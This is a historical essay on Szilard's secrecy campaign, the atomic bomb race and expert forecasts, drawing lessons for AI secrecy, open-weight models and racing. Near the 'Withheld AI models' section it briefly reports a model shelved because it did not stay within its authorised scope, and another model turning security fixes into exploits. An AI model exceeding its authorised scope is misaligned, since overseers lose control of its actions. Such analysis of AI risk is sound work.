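1. Rutherford and Fermi knew more about atomic nuclei than almost anyone.
2. Rutherford dismissed atomic power, and Fermi thought that a chain reaction was unlikely.
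3. Events proved them wrong soon afterwards.
4. So when leading AI researchers say that dangerous AI is impossible or far off, their saying so is weak evidence that it is.

The 24-hour interval makes the story more dramatic but adds little to the argument. The date of Szilard's idea is uncertain, and Lanouette writes that he walked around Bloomsbury for a week or two before it came to him. According to the New York Review of Books, Szilard most likely read about the speech in *Nature*, which did not report it until 16 September.

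More importantly, the problem took years to solve, not a day. Szilard thought of a condition that some element would have to meet. It took another five years to find the element, and the chemists who found it were looking for something else. The first reactor came nine years after Rutherford's speech, the first bomb nearly twelve, and a reactor first generated electricity in 1951. AI Impacts thinks it quite plausible that in 1934 even Szilard expected the bomb to be at least fifteen years away, but it took eleven.

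Szilard's letter to the Admiralty would be a stronger example for Russell. Nobody had worked harder on the chain reaction than Szilard or had more reason to believe in it, yet he gave it up in December 1938, the same week that Hahn and Strassmann sent off the discovery that would make it work. This is good evidence that a breakthrough can come without warning. It gives less support to the idea that a far-sighted outsider can see what the experts miss, because Szilard had stopped believing in the chain reaction too.

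Szilard objected that even Rutherford could not know what somebody else might invent. A scientist can rule out every possible method if a law of nature forbids the result, as the conservation of energy forbids perpetual motion. Rutherford had no such law. He had found only that the available methods would not work, which shows very little about methods nobody has thought of yet. Similarly, showing that today's language models cannot reach human-level intelligence would not show that no other kind of system can.

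### How much one remembered mistake shows

The people who turned Szilard away between 1934 and 1938 were mostly right. Beryllium and indium do not sustain a chain reaction, and dineutrons do not hold together. Hardly anyone remembers these dismissals, because nothing came of the ideas, but Rutherford's remark is famous because the atomic power he dismissed proved practical.

This kind of forgetting can badly distort the record. Suppose that leading experts have dismissed 1,000 proposed technologies. (All the numbers here are invented.) If experts are reliable, 20 of the dismissals turn out to be wrong, and if they are unreliable, 200 do. Someone who doesn't know whether experts are reliable starts by giving each possibility a probability of 50 per cent. People remember nine out of ten wrong dismissals but only one in a hundred correct ones.

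If the experts are reliable, people will remember 18 wrong dismissals and about 10 correct ones. About 65 per cent of the dismissals they remember will be wrong, although only 2 per cent of all the dismissals were. If the experts are unreliable, people will remember 180 wrong dismissals and 8 correct ones, so 96 per cent of those they remember will be wrong.

Now the person hears about one dismissal that turned out to be wrong. Bayes' rule is the standard way to revise a probability in the light of evidence. Here, since the two possibilities started out equal, the new probability that experts are unreliable is the chance of hearing about a failure if they are unreliable, divided by the sum of that chance and the chance of hearing about one if they are reliable. The result depends on where the case came from:

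| Where the case came from | Chance of a failure if experts are reliable | Chance of a failure if experts are unreliable | New probability that experts are unreliable |
|---|---|---|---|
| A random draw from all 1,000 dismissals | 2% | 20% | 91% |
| A random draw from the dismissals people remember | 65% | 96% | 60% |
| A deliberate search for a failure | almost 100% | almost 100% | 50% |

In the last row the person learns nothing, because anyone who searches 1,000 dismissals for one that proved wrong will find it whether or not experts are reliable. Rutherford's remark is closest to this case, because writers who want to show that experts can be wrong look for one who was.

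Fermi's estimate has a further problem as evidence, because events given a 10 per cent chance should happen about one time in ten. If he had given 10 per cent to twenty ideas and two had worked, his estimates would have been accurate, but a critic could still have quoted either of the two against him.

Warnings still deserve attention, because even if experts are wrong about only 2 per cent of the technologies they dismiss, that is far too often when a mistake could kill a great many people. Rabi made the same point to Fermi, and it holds whether or not experts are good forecasters.

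### Forecasts about AI

The experts are also less united about AI than they were about atomic power in 1934. In 2016, AI Impacts looked for precedents for AI safety work in which credible scientists were not very concerned, because people had suggested that this was true of AI. Szilard's patent fitted well because he was new to nuclear physics and could not interest its leading experts. By contrast, Geoffrey Hinton, who helped to invent the methods behind today's AI systems, signed the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. A reader who trusts experts less because of Rutherford should therefore also trust their warnings less.

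Researchers now collect forecasts about AI in advance and check them later, which gives better evidence than anecdotes. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) when AI would reach the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The superforecasters put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3 per cent. The experts put it at 8.6 per cent, close to Fermi's figure for the chain reaction. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the standard in July 2025. In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), which covers a newer set of forecasts, the institute says recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

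These forecasts are better evidence than Rutherford's remark, because the institute recorded them before anyone knew which would fail. But they cover only a few years, and general progress in AI raises scores on many tests at once. A panel that underestimates that progress will get many questions wrong together, so those errors are not independent signs of bias.

Well-placed people have also overestimated how quickly AI would advance. In 2016 Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would read scans better than they could within five years, but hospitals are still training them. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. His prediction was a little early even for his own company, Anthropic, whose *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its AI model, Claude, wrote over 80 per cent of the company's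 new code in May 2026.

These cases suggest that experts underestimate how fast AI will improve on tests and overestimate how fast it will change ordinary work. But only the test results come from a systematic record. Hinton's and Amodei's predictions are famous misses, and a writer who wants to show that AI people exaggerate can find them as easily as Russell found Rutherford. Nobody can yet score the forecasts that matter most to the comparison with Szilard, which are about when AI might become dangerous. The institute's median expert, for example, expects AI to outperform even very good professionals at nearly all non-physical work by about 2050, if it does so this century. Experts' underestimates of test scores are a reason to think that date may be too late, but they don't show by how much.

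## Keeping results out of print, 1939 to 1940

Szilard began asking for secrecy in 1935, nearly four years before physicists had a result worth keeping secret. He suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that researchers share dangerous results only with nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) reconstructs what happened next from the physicists' letters and from interviews. The leading British physicists thought the chain reaction unworkable, suspected that Szilard wanted to make money from his patent, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Szilard had expected this, and wrote that many people would think it too early to act until it was too late.

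### The attempt of spring 1939

On 2 February 1939, soon after he heard about fission, Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris. He said that fission might release neutrons, that this might lead to bombs, and that physicists might have to stop publishing on the subject. He didn't yet ask for anything. The letter was meant to explain a cable he would send if his colleagues in New York agreed on a plan. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned that he was working on fission, but said nothing about secrecy. When no cable came, the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

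The Columbia physicists had found the neutrons independently. They finished writing up their results on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent them to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Teller then pressed Fermi to keep the papers out of print. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he went along with the majority and asked the journal to wait. When he heard about the French paper, he thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published how many neutrons each fission releases, which was the crucial number. They took the dispute to George Pegram, a senior physicist who looked after the group's interests at Columbia.

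While Pegram made up his mind, Szilard's friends recruited other laboratories. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled his friend Hans Halban, who worked with Joliot-Curie. Weisskopf proposed that physicists still send their papers to journals, to establish who had been first, but that the journals print nothing until it was clear that publication would do no harm. In the meantime, laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised to support the plan in Britain. Bohr doubted that fission could cause a devastating explosion, or that anyone could hide important results from military experts, but he drafted a letter asking his institute in Copenhagen to hold back its results. A group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington agreed to withhold future papers. The organisers also recruited the editor of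 the *Physical Review*, who handled nearly all the important physics papers in the United States. By early April, the French were the main group that had not yet agreed.

Joliot-Curie and his team discussed the proposal at length. He disliked secrecy on principle, and the team thought that nuclear power was much closer than a bomb. They were right about the only bomb anyone had then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. They also wanted to publish first because they needed money to develop nuclear power. They doubted that every laboratory would honour an unprecedented pact, especially one promoted, as far as they knew, by two refugees with only loose ties to Columbia. And they expected privately circulated papers to reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway. Weart thinks they might have found the plan more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to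 them.

A press error made matters worse. In February an American news service had reported that the Carnegie group had seen neutrons from uranium. These were delayed neutrons, which the fragments of a split nucleus give off some seconds later, and they are too few to sustain a chain reaction. But in March the same service described the French discovery as a confirmation of the Carnegie result, so the French thought the Americans were already giving the secret away. They cabled that the proposal was "very reasonable but comes too late". Szilard explained that the Carnegie result was harmless and asked again, but Joliot-Curie answered that he would publish now. Pegram decided secrecy was hopeless, and the Columbia group told the *Physical Review* to print its papers.

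### The number of neutrons

The French sent their second paper to *Nature* on 7 April, and it appeared on the 22nd. They had measured about 3.5 neutrons per fission, while the Columbia group had estimated about two. Wellerstein noted in his interview with Grace that the accepted figure is now about 2.5.

If each fission releases two neutrons, half of them must cause another fission for k to reach 1. The share falls to 40 per cent with 2.5 neutrons and to 29 per cent with 3.5. The Columbia estimate therefore made a chain reaction look barely possible, while the French one allowed for many neutrons to be lost.

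Several governments heard about the French result within weeks. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn the government and begin experiments with uranium. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the Reich Ministry of Education, while Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Ord dates a secret German meeting on fission to 29 April, a week after the paper came out, and says the War Office started a secret project straight afterwards. The paper may also have led Soviet physicists to write to their Academy of Sciences, though Weart is less sure of that.

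Weart writes that the campaign came "within an inch of success" before it failed. That seems too generous, because French silence would probably have gained months rather than years. The secret would have lasted only until a German laboratory measured the neutrons for itself. The measurement took ingenuity and a strong radioactive source, and only the groups in Paris and New York were attempting it. But Ord points out that Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Oppenheimer all thought of a chain reaction within about a week of one another once they knew about fission. German physicists could easily have done the same.

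### Why one refusal was enough

Germany needed to read the result only once, so the plan could work only if every laboratory that had the result kept quiet. If each laboratory independently had a 90 per cent chance of doing so (an invented figure), the chance that all of them would is 59 per cent for five laboratories, 35 per cent for ten and 12 per cent for twenty.

Each laboratory also tries to guess what the others will do, which makes an agreement even more fragile. A laboratory that stays silent while another publishes loses the credit and keeps nothing secret. The French could therefore have preferred that everyone stay silent and still had good reason to publish if they expected someone else to do so, and Fermi's letter had given them grounds to expect it.

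Szilard thought the Americans could pressure Joliot-Curie by withholding their results even if he kept publishing, because they would see his work and he wouldn't see theirs. This might have worked eventually, but the Germans would have read every French paper published in the meantime. Weisskopf's proposal was better designed because recording the date of each paper removed the fear of losing credit, one of the main reasons to publish. It didn't address the French team's other worry, that it would struggle to raise money without published discoveries.

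### The secrets of 1940

When war broke out in September 1939, physicists in Germany, France and Britain stopped publishing on fission. Most of those in the still-neutral United States kept publishing. Szilard hoped that the government's new uranium committee would organise secrecy. He suggested extra pay for young physicists to compensate them for giving up papers that could establish their reputations. The committee did almost nothing. In April 1940 an admiral attending as an observer suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

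Szilard was already doing so. In February he had finished a paper concluding that a nuclear reactor would very likely work, and had asked the *Physical Review* not to print it. He also persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof. Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and found that it absorbs very few, so graphite might make a good moderator. When Szilard asked Fermi to keep the figure secret, Fermi lost his temper. But Pegram had changed his mind since 1939 and asked Fermi to withhold it.

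In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a paper predicting that uranium-238 in a reactor would turn into a new element, later named plutonium, which would also undergo fission. Turner hadn't realised that this was the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied that his own paper was secret, which implied that there was an official policy, and Turner asked the *Physical Review* to delay publication.

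On 15 June the same journal published a paper by Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson of Berkeley, who had made neptunium by bombarding uranium with neutrons. This was the first step in the process that Turner had described, but McMillan and Abelson had seen no connection with fission. Szilard could do little about physicists who did not know that they had something to hide. Physicists as far away as Britain protested the paper's publication.

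Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, found a more reliable method. As chairman of a uranium subcommittee at the National Research Council, he asked journal editors, on his own initiative, to send him every paper on fission before they printed it. His committee would let harmless papers through, show sensitive ones only to a limited number of researchers, and publish those later with their original dates. German troops were by then pursuing what remained of the French army, and the editors agreed. Ernest Lawrence, who ran the Berkeley laboratory, told Breit that he would have opposed such a procedure six months earlier. Within weeks, and without government help, the committee controlled everything American physicists published about fission. When Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley discovered plutonium the following winter, it sent the *Physical Review* two letters that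 the journal held until after the war. According to Inference (2021), the journal printed one of them in 1946 with a note that it had been "voluntarily withheld".

Breit succeeded partly because he needed fewer people to agree. The war had already stopped the Europeans from publishing, and a few editors could block an American paper whether or not its author agreed.

### Graphite and the German reactor

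Withholding the carbon measurement is often considered the campaign's greatest success. In January 1941 Walther Bothe, a physicist in Heidelberg, measured how far neutrons travel through graphite before a nucleus captures them. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor projects, gives the usual account, in which Bothe found a distance of about 35 centimetres instead of the correct figure of about 50 and concluded that graphite would not work. Germany then depended on heavy water from Norway, a supply that Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly cut off. Weart writes that if the American figure had appeared in print, the course of the war might conceivably have changed.

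Bothe's distance is called the diffusion length, L. Physicists use it to calculate how readily a material absorbs neutrons:

σₐ = 1 / (3N²σₛL²)

N is the number of atoms in a given volume. The cross sections, σₐ and σₛ, measure how likely an atom is to absorb a neutron or to scatter it in a new direction. Because L is squared in the formula, a diffusion length of 35 centimetres instead of 50 means about twice as much absorption.

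Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, went back to the wartime reports and found that both Bothe and Fermi had used a value of σₛ that was about a fifth too low. Both therefore overestimated absorption. After correcting for this, Park and his colleagues compared the German graphite with the American grades:

| Material | Absorption (millibarns) | Impurities (equivalent parts per million of boron) |
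|---|---|---|
| Siemens graphite, used by Bothe | 7.7 | 6.6 |
| American AGX | 5.5 | 3.4 |
| American Speer | 4.5 | 1.9 |
| American AGOT | 4.1 | 1.4 |
| Pure carbon | 3.2 | none |

Bothe's measurement was fairly accurate, but his graphite was poor. It absorbed nearly twice as many neutrons as the best American grade, which is about the difference usually attributed to his error. Werner Heisenberg, the leading theorist in the German project, later blamed air trapped between the blocks. But Park and colleagues calculated that even 1 per cent of air would have raised the absorption to 17.7 millibarns.

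Bothe wrongly blamed the carbon itself for the neutron absorption. To find out how much the impurities absorbed, he burned some of the graphite and tested the ash, which accounted for only 1.7 of the 9.2 millibarns he had measured. Boron absorbs neutrons very strongly, but much of it escapes as a gas when graphite burns, and nobody fully understood this loss until the 1950s. Wilhelm Hanle in Göttingen detected the boron a few months after Bothe's test, but Bothe apparently never heard about it directly.

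Publishing the American figure in 1940 could have shown the Germans that carbon was suitable and their graphite was too impure, but they probably could not have obtained enough clean graphite. The Americans made theirs from petroleum coke, and the best grades came from a Pennsylvania coke with unusually little boron. Siemens had imported American petroleum coke until January 1940 and later had to use coke made from coal. Hotter furnaces would have removed many of the metals but not the boron. EPJ H's *Revisiting the failure of Germany’s wartime nuclear program* adds that Fermi's own tests in January 1941 were as discouraging as Bothe's, and that graphite became practical in the United States only after the discovery of the Pennsylvania coke later that year.

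Ord gives another reason to doubt that secrecy about graphite mattered much. Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in the *Physical Review* in 1940, but the Germans seem not to have noticed. They might have paid more attention to a paper by Fermi. The Soviet physicists themselves made little use of the result. They considered only a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite, which cannot sustain a chain reaction with natural uranium, and did not think of placing lumps of uranium at intervals in the graphite.

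Secrecy may also have misled America's British allies. They too had concluded that graphite was a poor moderator, and they learned otherwise only when the Americans told them.

### Did the secrecy slow Germany down?

Katja Grace worked from original documents, published histories and two interviews. According to MIRI's summary, she found that Szilard's patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military, but that his later efforts kept many sensitive results out of print. She concluded that these efforts probably slowed the German project "in expectation". That is a judgement about the odds at the time, so it can be right even though Germany turned out to be far behind for other reasons. The summary also says that the effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal. This doesn't fit Weart's account, in which the graphite result, Turner's paper and Breit's committee all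 came a year later.

Nobody in 1940 knew how the German project would turn out, so secrecy was a sensible precaution. But the individual secrets mattered less than the physicists hoped. Weart thinks Turner's paper could have given the Germans an essential clue, but according to Ord, they worked out the idea of a plutonium bomb themselves in July 1940, only two months after Turner. The Soviet Union overlooked the neptunium paper for three years, until its spies reported that plutonium could be used in a bomb.

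A published result helps a rival only if the rival's scientists can see why it matters. Physicists in several countries were waiting to learn how many neutrons fission released, so they acted on the French paper at once, but few of them knew what neptunium could be used for.

Wellerstein thinks the campaign's most important effect was on institutions. It gave physicists their first serious system for checking papers for security, which developed in stages between 1939 and 1943 into the army's secrecy around the Manhattan Project. The people who set up the system expected it to be temporary.

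### How the Soviet Union found out

Secrecy can give information away. Soviet physicists noticed that the names of prominent American scientists had disappeared from the journals, and inferred that the United States was working on a bomb. The first edition of Smyth's official report, released on 12 August 1945, included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which products of fission absorb the neutrons a reactor needs. The second edition left it out. Soviet readers compared the two editions sentence by sentence and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

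Soviet spies obtained much more. In September 1941 John Cairncross, private secretary to a British minister, passed on a summary of a report, completed two months earlier, in which a British committee had found a bomb feasible. Klaus Fuchs, a German physicist who had joined the British project and then worked at Los Alamos, later supplied detailed plans of the plutonium bomb. By one Soviet estimate, the spies supplied 10,000 typed pages in all. Historians often estimate that this material saved the Soviet project one to two years.

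Ord infers that even if an AI developer were as secure as Los Alamos, its key ideas would leak roughly two months to two years after each breakthrough. Some secrets lasted longer. The Americans had the idea of a plutonium bomb in May 1940, and the Soviet Union learned of it nearly three years later, in March 1943. The estimate also rests on one unusually successful spying operation, which recruited many of its agents from communist organisations. Ord accepts that this may not happen again, though he suggests people who believe in open technology might leak secrets for similar reasons.

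### Withheld AI models

The best-known early attempt to hold back an AI system came in February 2019, when OpenAI announced a language model called GPT-2. The company released only a small version at first because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce misleading text. It released larger versions in stages, ending with the full model in November. By then, two researchers from Brown University had published their own copy. The delay gave people some time to look for misuse, but OpenAI could not have kept such a model from the public by itself.

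Developers still hold models back. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 but limited its full hacking abilities to a small group of testers, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. Later that month Reuters reported, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had dropped plans to release Astra's successor because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Unlike the physicists, OpenAI restricted the use of a product without hiding that it was possible. Rivals therefore learned that such a system could be built. Ord regards the same fact about the atomic bomb, that it could be built, as one of its most important secrets. The Soviet Union expanded its own project as soon as Hiroshima had proved that a bomb would work.

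Other developers catch up quickly. Open-weight models are ones whose weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, anyone can download. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that since January 2026 the best of them have been four months behind closed models on average. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an estimate of about three months from October 2025, and one of six to seven months for hacking ability from October 2026. The gap may be wider than the general figures suggest, because *How far behind are open models* found that public tests understate it by almost a factor of two. However, some outside companies that host the open models may run them badly, which would make the models look worse than they are.

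The four-month gap falls within Ord's range, but he was estimating how soon a secret would leak. A developer can catch up without a leak, by using published research or making the same discovery independently. The short gap therefore shows only that secrecy gives AI companies a short lead, not that they are bad at keeping secrets.

AI companies also have more reason to want secrecy than the physicists did. Fermi and Joliot-Curie risked losing credit if they didn't publish, whereas a company can lose money if competitors learn its methods. But companies keep secret whatever is profitable, which may have little to do with what is dangerous. A company may hide a harmless way to cut its costs while selling access to a model that can help hackers.

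An agreement would also need many more members. Only two groups were measuring the neutrons in March 1939, but Epoch's data on recent models include at least nine developers in the United States and China. Some of them release their models' weights as a matter of policy, and nobody can recall the weights once other people have copied them. An equivalent of Breit's committee couldn't stop a paper by writing to a few editors, because AI researchers can post their work online themselves.

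The greatest difference is that some AI research makes everyone safer only if it spreads. No physicist in Szilard's circle wanted the Germans to learn anything about chain reactions. But a company that discovers how to prevent loss of control has a reason to tell its competitors, since an accident at one of them could harm everyone. Ord also argues that developers need to work on safety alongside their other research, because rivals will be close behind and there will be almost no time for it after a breakthrough. If developers keep their safety work secret, other researchers cannot check it. Bothe's mistake about carbon persisted partly because a colleague's correction never reached him.

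Publishing safety work has its own risks. Epoch gave GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, the code for security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks on six releases, for about $1,000 each. Research on controlling AI can have a similar drawback, because making a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it more useful to people who want to do harm.

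## Building the bomb because Germany might

In February 1939 Szilard was asking physicists to keep quiet about chain reactions, and by August he was asking the American government to support research on them. He saw no conflict between the two requests, because secrecy could at best delay a German bomb, and if Germany was going to build one anyway, he did not want Hitler to be the only person who had one.

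### The argument for a counter-threat

Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, made the case for a bomb to the British government. They expected it to release as much energy as 1,000 tons of dynamite and to destroy the centre of a big city. The wind would spread radioactive material, so Britain probably couldn't use the bomb without killing large numbers of civilians, and they thought this might make it unsuitable as a British weapon. They still urged the government to start production as soon as possible. Their reasoning went like this:

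1. A bomb needs only about a pound of uranium-235, and the cost of separating it is "certainly not prohibitive".
2. All the theory behind the idea is already in print, so Germany may be working on it.
3. No shelter could protect a large population.
4. The most effective reply to a German bomb is therefore the threat of a similar one.
5. Separating the uranium takes several months at best, so a country that waits until Germany has a bomb will be too late.

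Frisch and Peierls admitted that they had no information about German work, and that perhaps nobody in Germany had thought of separating uranium for a bomb. Their argument works without that information, because its second step claims only that a German bomb is possible. This is an advantage when nobody knows what the rival is doing, but it also means that the argument can be defeated only by good evidence that Germany had no project, which is hard to get.

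The American Nuclear Society's *The Frisch-Peierls memorandum* describes Britain's threat to retaliate with its own bomb as an early form of mutually assured destruction. Britain didn't have to finish first for the threat to work, as long as it had a bomb soon enough to retaliate. The threat made sense only against an opponent that had a bomb or a good chance of getting one, and the memorandum gives no reason to bomb a country that had neither.

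The fifth step looked stronger than it was because Frisch and Peierls thought a German separation plant could be too small to attract attention. They thought so partly because of their error about the critical mass. The American project employed more than 125,000 people at its peak. Frisch and Peierls did propose watching the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia, German purchases of uranium abroad, and the movements of Klaus Clusius, a Munich chemist who had invented the best separation method.

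### Einstein's letter and the British report

In the popular account, the race began with Einstein. Time declares that the Manhattan Project "was born" when he signed Szilard's letter to Roosevelt.

Einstein and Szilard's letter was tentative about the bomb. The Jewish Chronicle's *On this day the Einstein-Szilard letter* quotes the letter's warning that "extremely powerful bombs of a new type" were conceivable. Einstein and Szilard thought such bombs might be too heavy for an aircraft to carry. As evidence of German interest, they mentioned that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines.

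Wellerstein (2014), in *A bomb without Einstein?*, doubts that the letter made much difference. Roosevelt had already heard about fission. The committee he set up in response paid for experiments and wrote reports, and by early 1941 it had concluded that a bomb was possible in theory but unlikely any time soon. Wellerstein told Grace that without this committee, a similar one would probably have formed elsewhere in the government, perhaps at the Naval Research Laboratory, which was already looking into fission.

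On his account, the decisive push came from Britain. In July 1941, Britain's MAUD Committee found that a bomb was feasible. It forecast that one could be ready by the end of 1943 and would be likely to decide the war (quoted in International Churchill Society, 2013). The British sent the report to Lyman Briggs, who chaired the American committee, and he filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence about the British results, and both men pressed for action. Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research, then took the uranium work away from Briggs's committee.

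The US programme spent about $15 million in the three years to September 1942 and $1.8 billion in the next three. Ord blames the slow start largely on Briggs, although Briggs had lost control of the work well before September 1942. Ord also lists Bush among the people who held the programme back in its early years, while Wellerstein considers him probably the most important single person in getting the Manhattan Project started. Both can be right, since Bush resisted until the British report persuaded him and then pushed hard.

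The MAUD report estimated that a plant able to make ten uranium bombs a year would cost $20 million, but the American plants cost more than 40 times that. In late 1942, Bush put the cost of the whole project at $400 million, a fifth of the final figure. His timing was better, because he expected production to begin around the start of 1945. The governments might still have gone ahead if they had known the true cost, which was equal to about nine days of American war spending, but they would have been much harder to persuade.

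Wellerstein's case is convincing on the dates, because the commitment came two years after the letter and soon after the British report. He allows that the early committee may have kept some physicists from moving to other war work. If he is right, Einstein's letter did less to start the race than the British report, which made the bomb look cheap and quick to build.

He also explains why people remember the letter. The government slipped it into many early copies of Smyth's official history. Einstein was a well-known pacifist, so if even he had thought the bomb necessary, it was hard for anyone else to object.

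### What the Allies believed about Germany

Allied scientists had good reasons to worry. The New York Review of Books mentions the German interest in heavy water and the discovery of fission in Berlin. Heisenberg had also stayed in Germany. But the Allies' fear was at its height just as the Germans were deciding not to build a bomb:

| Date | What the Allies believed | What Germany had done |
|---|---|---|
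| August 1939 | Einstein warned of German interest in uranium | The War Office had started a secret project that spring |
| March 1940 | Frisch and Peierls had no information but thought a German bomb "quite conceivable" | Physicists were working on reactors, and saw the use of plutonium in July |
| June 1942 | Arthur Compton, who ran the Chicago laboratory, feared German bombs in 1943 | A test reactor had produced more neutrons than it absorbed in April, but the government chose not to attempt a bomb on an industrial scale |
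| Winter 1943–44 | British intelligence found no serious bomb project, but General Leslie Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, would not rely on this | Research continued on a small scale |
| June 1944 | Henry Stimson, the Secretary of War, told congressmen about the race in the past tense | Research continued on a small scale |
| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit, who led the scientific search for German work, concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon | No reactor had sustained a chain reaction |
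| Spring 1945 | Allied teams captured the scientists and their materials, which settled the matter | The last reactor had come close to a chain reaction |

Compton had no intelligence reports on the German program in 1942. He reasoned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, they might be a year ahead. He was roughly right about their knowledge, but he also assumed that they would draw the same conclusion from it. The Germans thought a bomb would take too much effort and come too late for the war, and they doubted that anyone else could build one in time. Some accounts say they gave up the idea in June 1942, while the Nuclear Museum's *The Race for the Bomb* says they had done so by the end of that year.

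The Allies raced to build the bomb because they overestimated Germany. The German physicists were just as wrong about their rivals, and did not race because they underestimated them. Bernstein and Cassidy write that the Germans believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima, by which time they were prisoners in England.

Ord is surprised that the Allies spied so little on the German project, given how hard they worked to sabotage its heavy water supply. Groves set up a dedicated intelligence group only in late 1943. Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that the British already had the answer in the summer of 1942 and failed to share it. A source at the Norwegian heavy-water plant had told them that the shipments went to only two addresses, a physics institute in Berlin and a factory in Leipzig, which suggested that the work was still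 experimental. But American physicists were also working in several university laboratories that summer. A German spy who saw no central bomb factory in the United States would have drawn the same conclusion, which would have been wrong within months.

By the end of 1943 the British had much better evidence. They could account for Heisenberg's movements, and they saw no sign of the industrial effort that a bomb would need. Groves replied in January 1944 that there were still reports of German uranium stocks and of early interest among German scientists, and that he could not disregard the threat until someone explained these away. He had a point, because an intelligence service can miss a secret project. But he was asking for proof that no project existed, which he could get only by capturing the German laboratories. Preston (2017) stresses this uncertainty and dates the Allies' knowledge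 to shortly before Germany surrendered. They became certain only then, but they had grounds to seriously doubt the threat more than a year earlier.

### Rotblat and the people who stayed

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. In an interview quoted in *Joseph Rotblat* (Underwood, 2009), he later said he could see from the beginning that his reason for being there was not really valid, because if the bomb was taking the Americans so long, the Germans were unlikely to finish first. He stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut.

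That March, Groves said over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat describes this in *Rotblat Account* as a disagreeable shock, since thousands of Soviet soldiers were dying every day in the war against Germany. But he stayed until he learned, towards the end of the year, that the Germans had abandoned their project. He then left the Manhattan Project, sailing for Britain on Christmas Eve, and is the only scientist known to have left for this reason.

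Security officers at Los Alamos had a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He easily showed that the reports were invented. The head of intelligence conceded that the file was worthless but still forbade him to tell anyone why he was leaving. Rotblat agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left behind in Poland. The other scientists therefore didn't hear that he was leaving because Germany had given up its bomb project, although many of them had also joined out of fear of a German bomb.

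The scientists who stayed most often told Rotblat that they wanted to find out whether the calculations were right. Some thought the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and some feared for their careers. Rotblat believed most of the scientists were content to let others decide how to use their work. He was writing forty years later about colleagues who had chosen differently, so he may not be entirely fair to them. He is also critical of himself and admits that he might do the same again in a similar war.

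The reason for the project changed while the work went on. Makhijani quotes Rotblat as saying that the scientists had never expected the United States to use the bomb against Japan. Bush told Roosevelt as early as June 1943 that the programme's emphasis would shift if the target was Japan instead of Germany. Byers (2002) writes in *Physicists and the decision to drop the bomb* that the fear of a German bomb was fading that year, and many scientists had begun to worry about the world after the war. Los Alamos scientists tested their bomb ten weeks after Germany surrendered. Some of the project's scientists petitioned against using it on Japan without warning, but the project continued.

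Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing". Neffe writes in *Albert Einstein and the Atomic Bomb* that Einstein regretted the letter more than any other step in his life. His regret depended on Germany's failure, which he could not have known about in 1939. If Wellerstein is right about the letter, doing nothing might not have changed much.

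### Was it a mistake to race?

Ord thinks it was reasonable to race Germany, given what the scientists knew. Germany had committed itself to nuclear research earlier than the United States, and it had enough industry to build a bomb, since by his account it spent more on the V-2 rocket than the Americans spent on the bomb. It mainly lacked outstanding scientists, because the Nazis had driven so many out. About half of the German nuclear physicists cited in the literature before 1933 had emigrated. Ord accepts that signs of the American project slightly accelerated the German one. But the scientists were most afraid that only Hitler would have the bomb, and an Allied bomb did protect against that.

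Haydn Belfield, who works on the risks of AI, puts more weight on the fact that there was no race. In his view, the scientists' main achievement was to bring about nuclear weapons perhaps a decade sooner, while Stalin was in power. He sees the same pattern in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s, when American analysts believed that the Soviet Union would soon have hundreds of long-range missiles. By 1961 the intelligence services could find only four, against about forty American ones, but the United States had already sped up its own programme. Belfield concludes that scientists should be highly confident that a rival is sprinting before they call for a sprint of their own.

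The missile gap is a good warning, but Belfield chose his main cases because the race turned out to be imaginary, so they don't show how often such fears are wrong. He mentions that intelligence services also make the opposite mistake, as when the Americans estimated that the Soviet Union would need a decade to build a bomb and it took four years.

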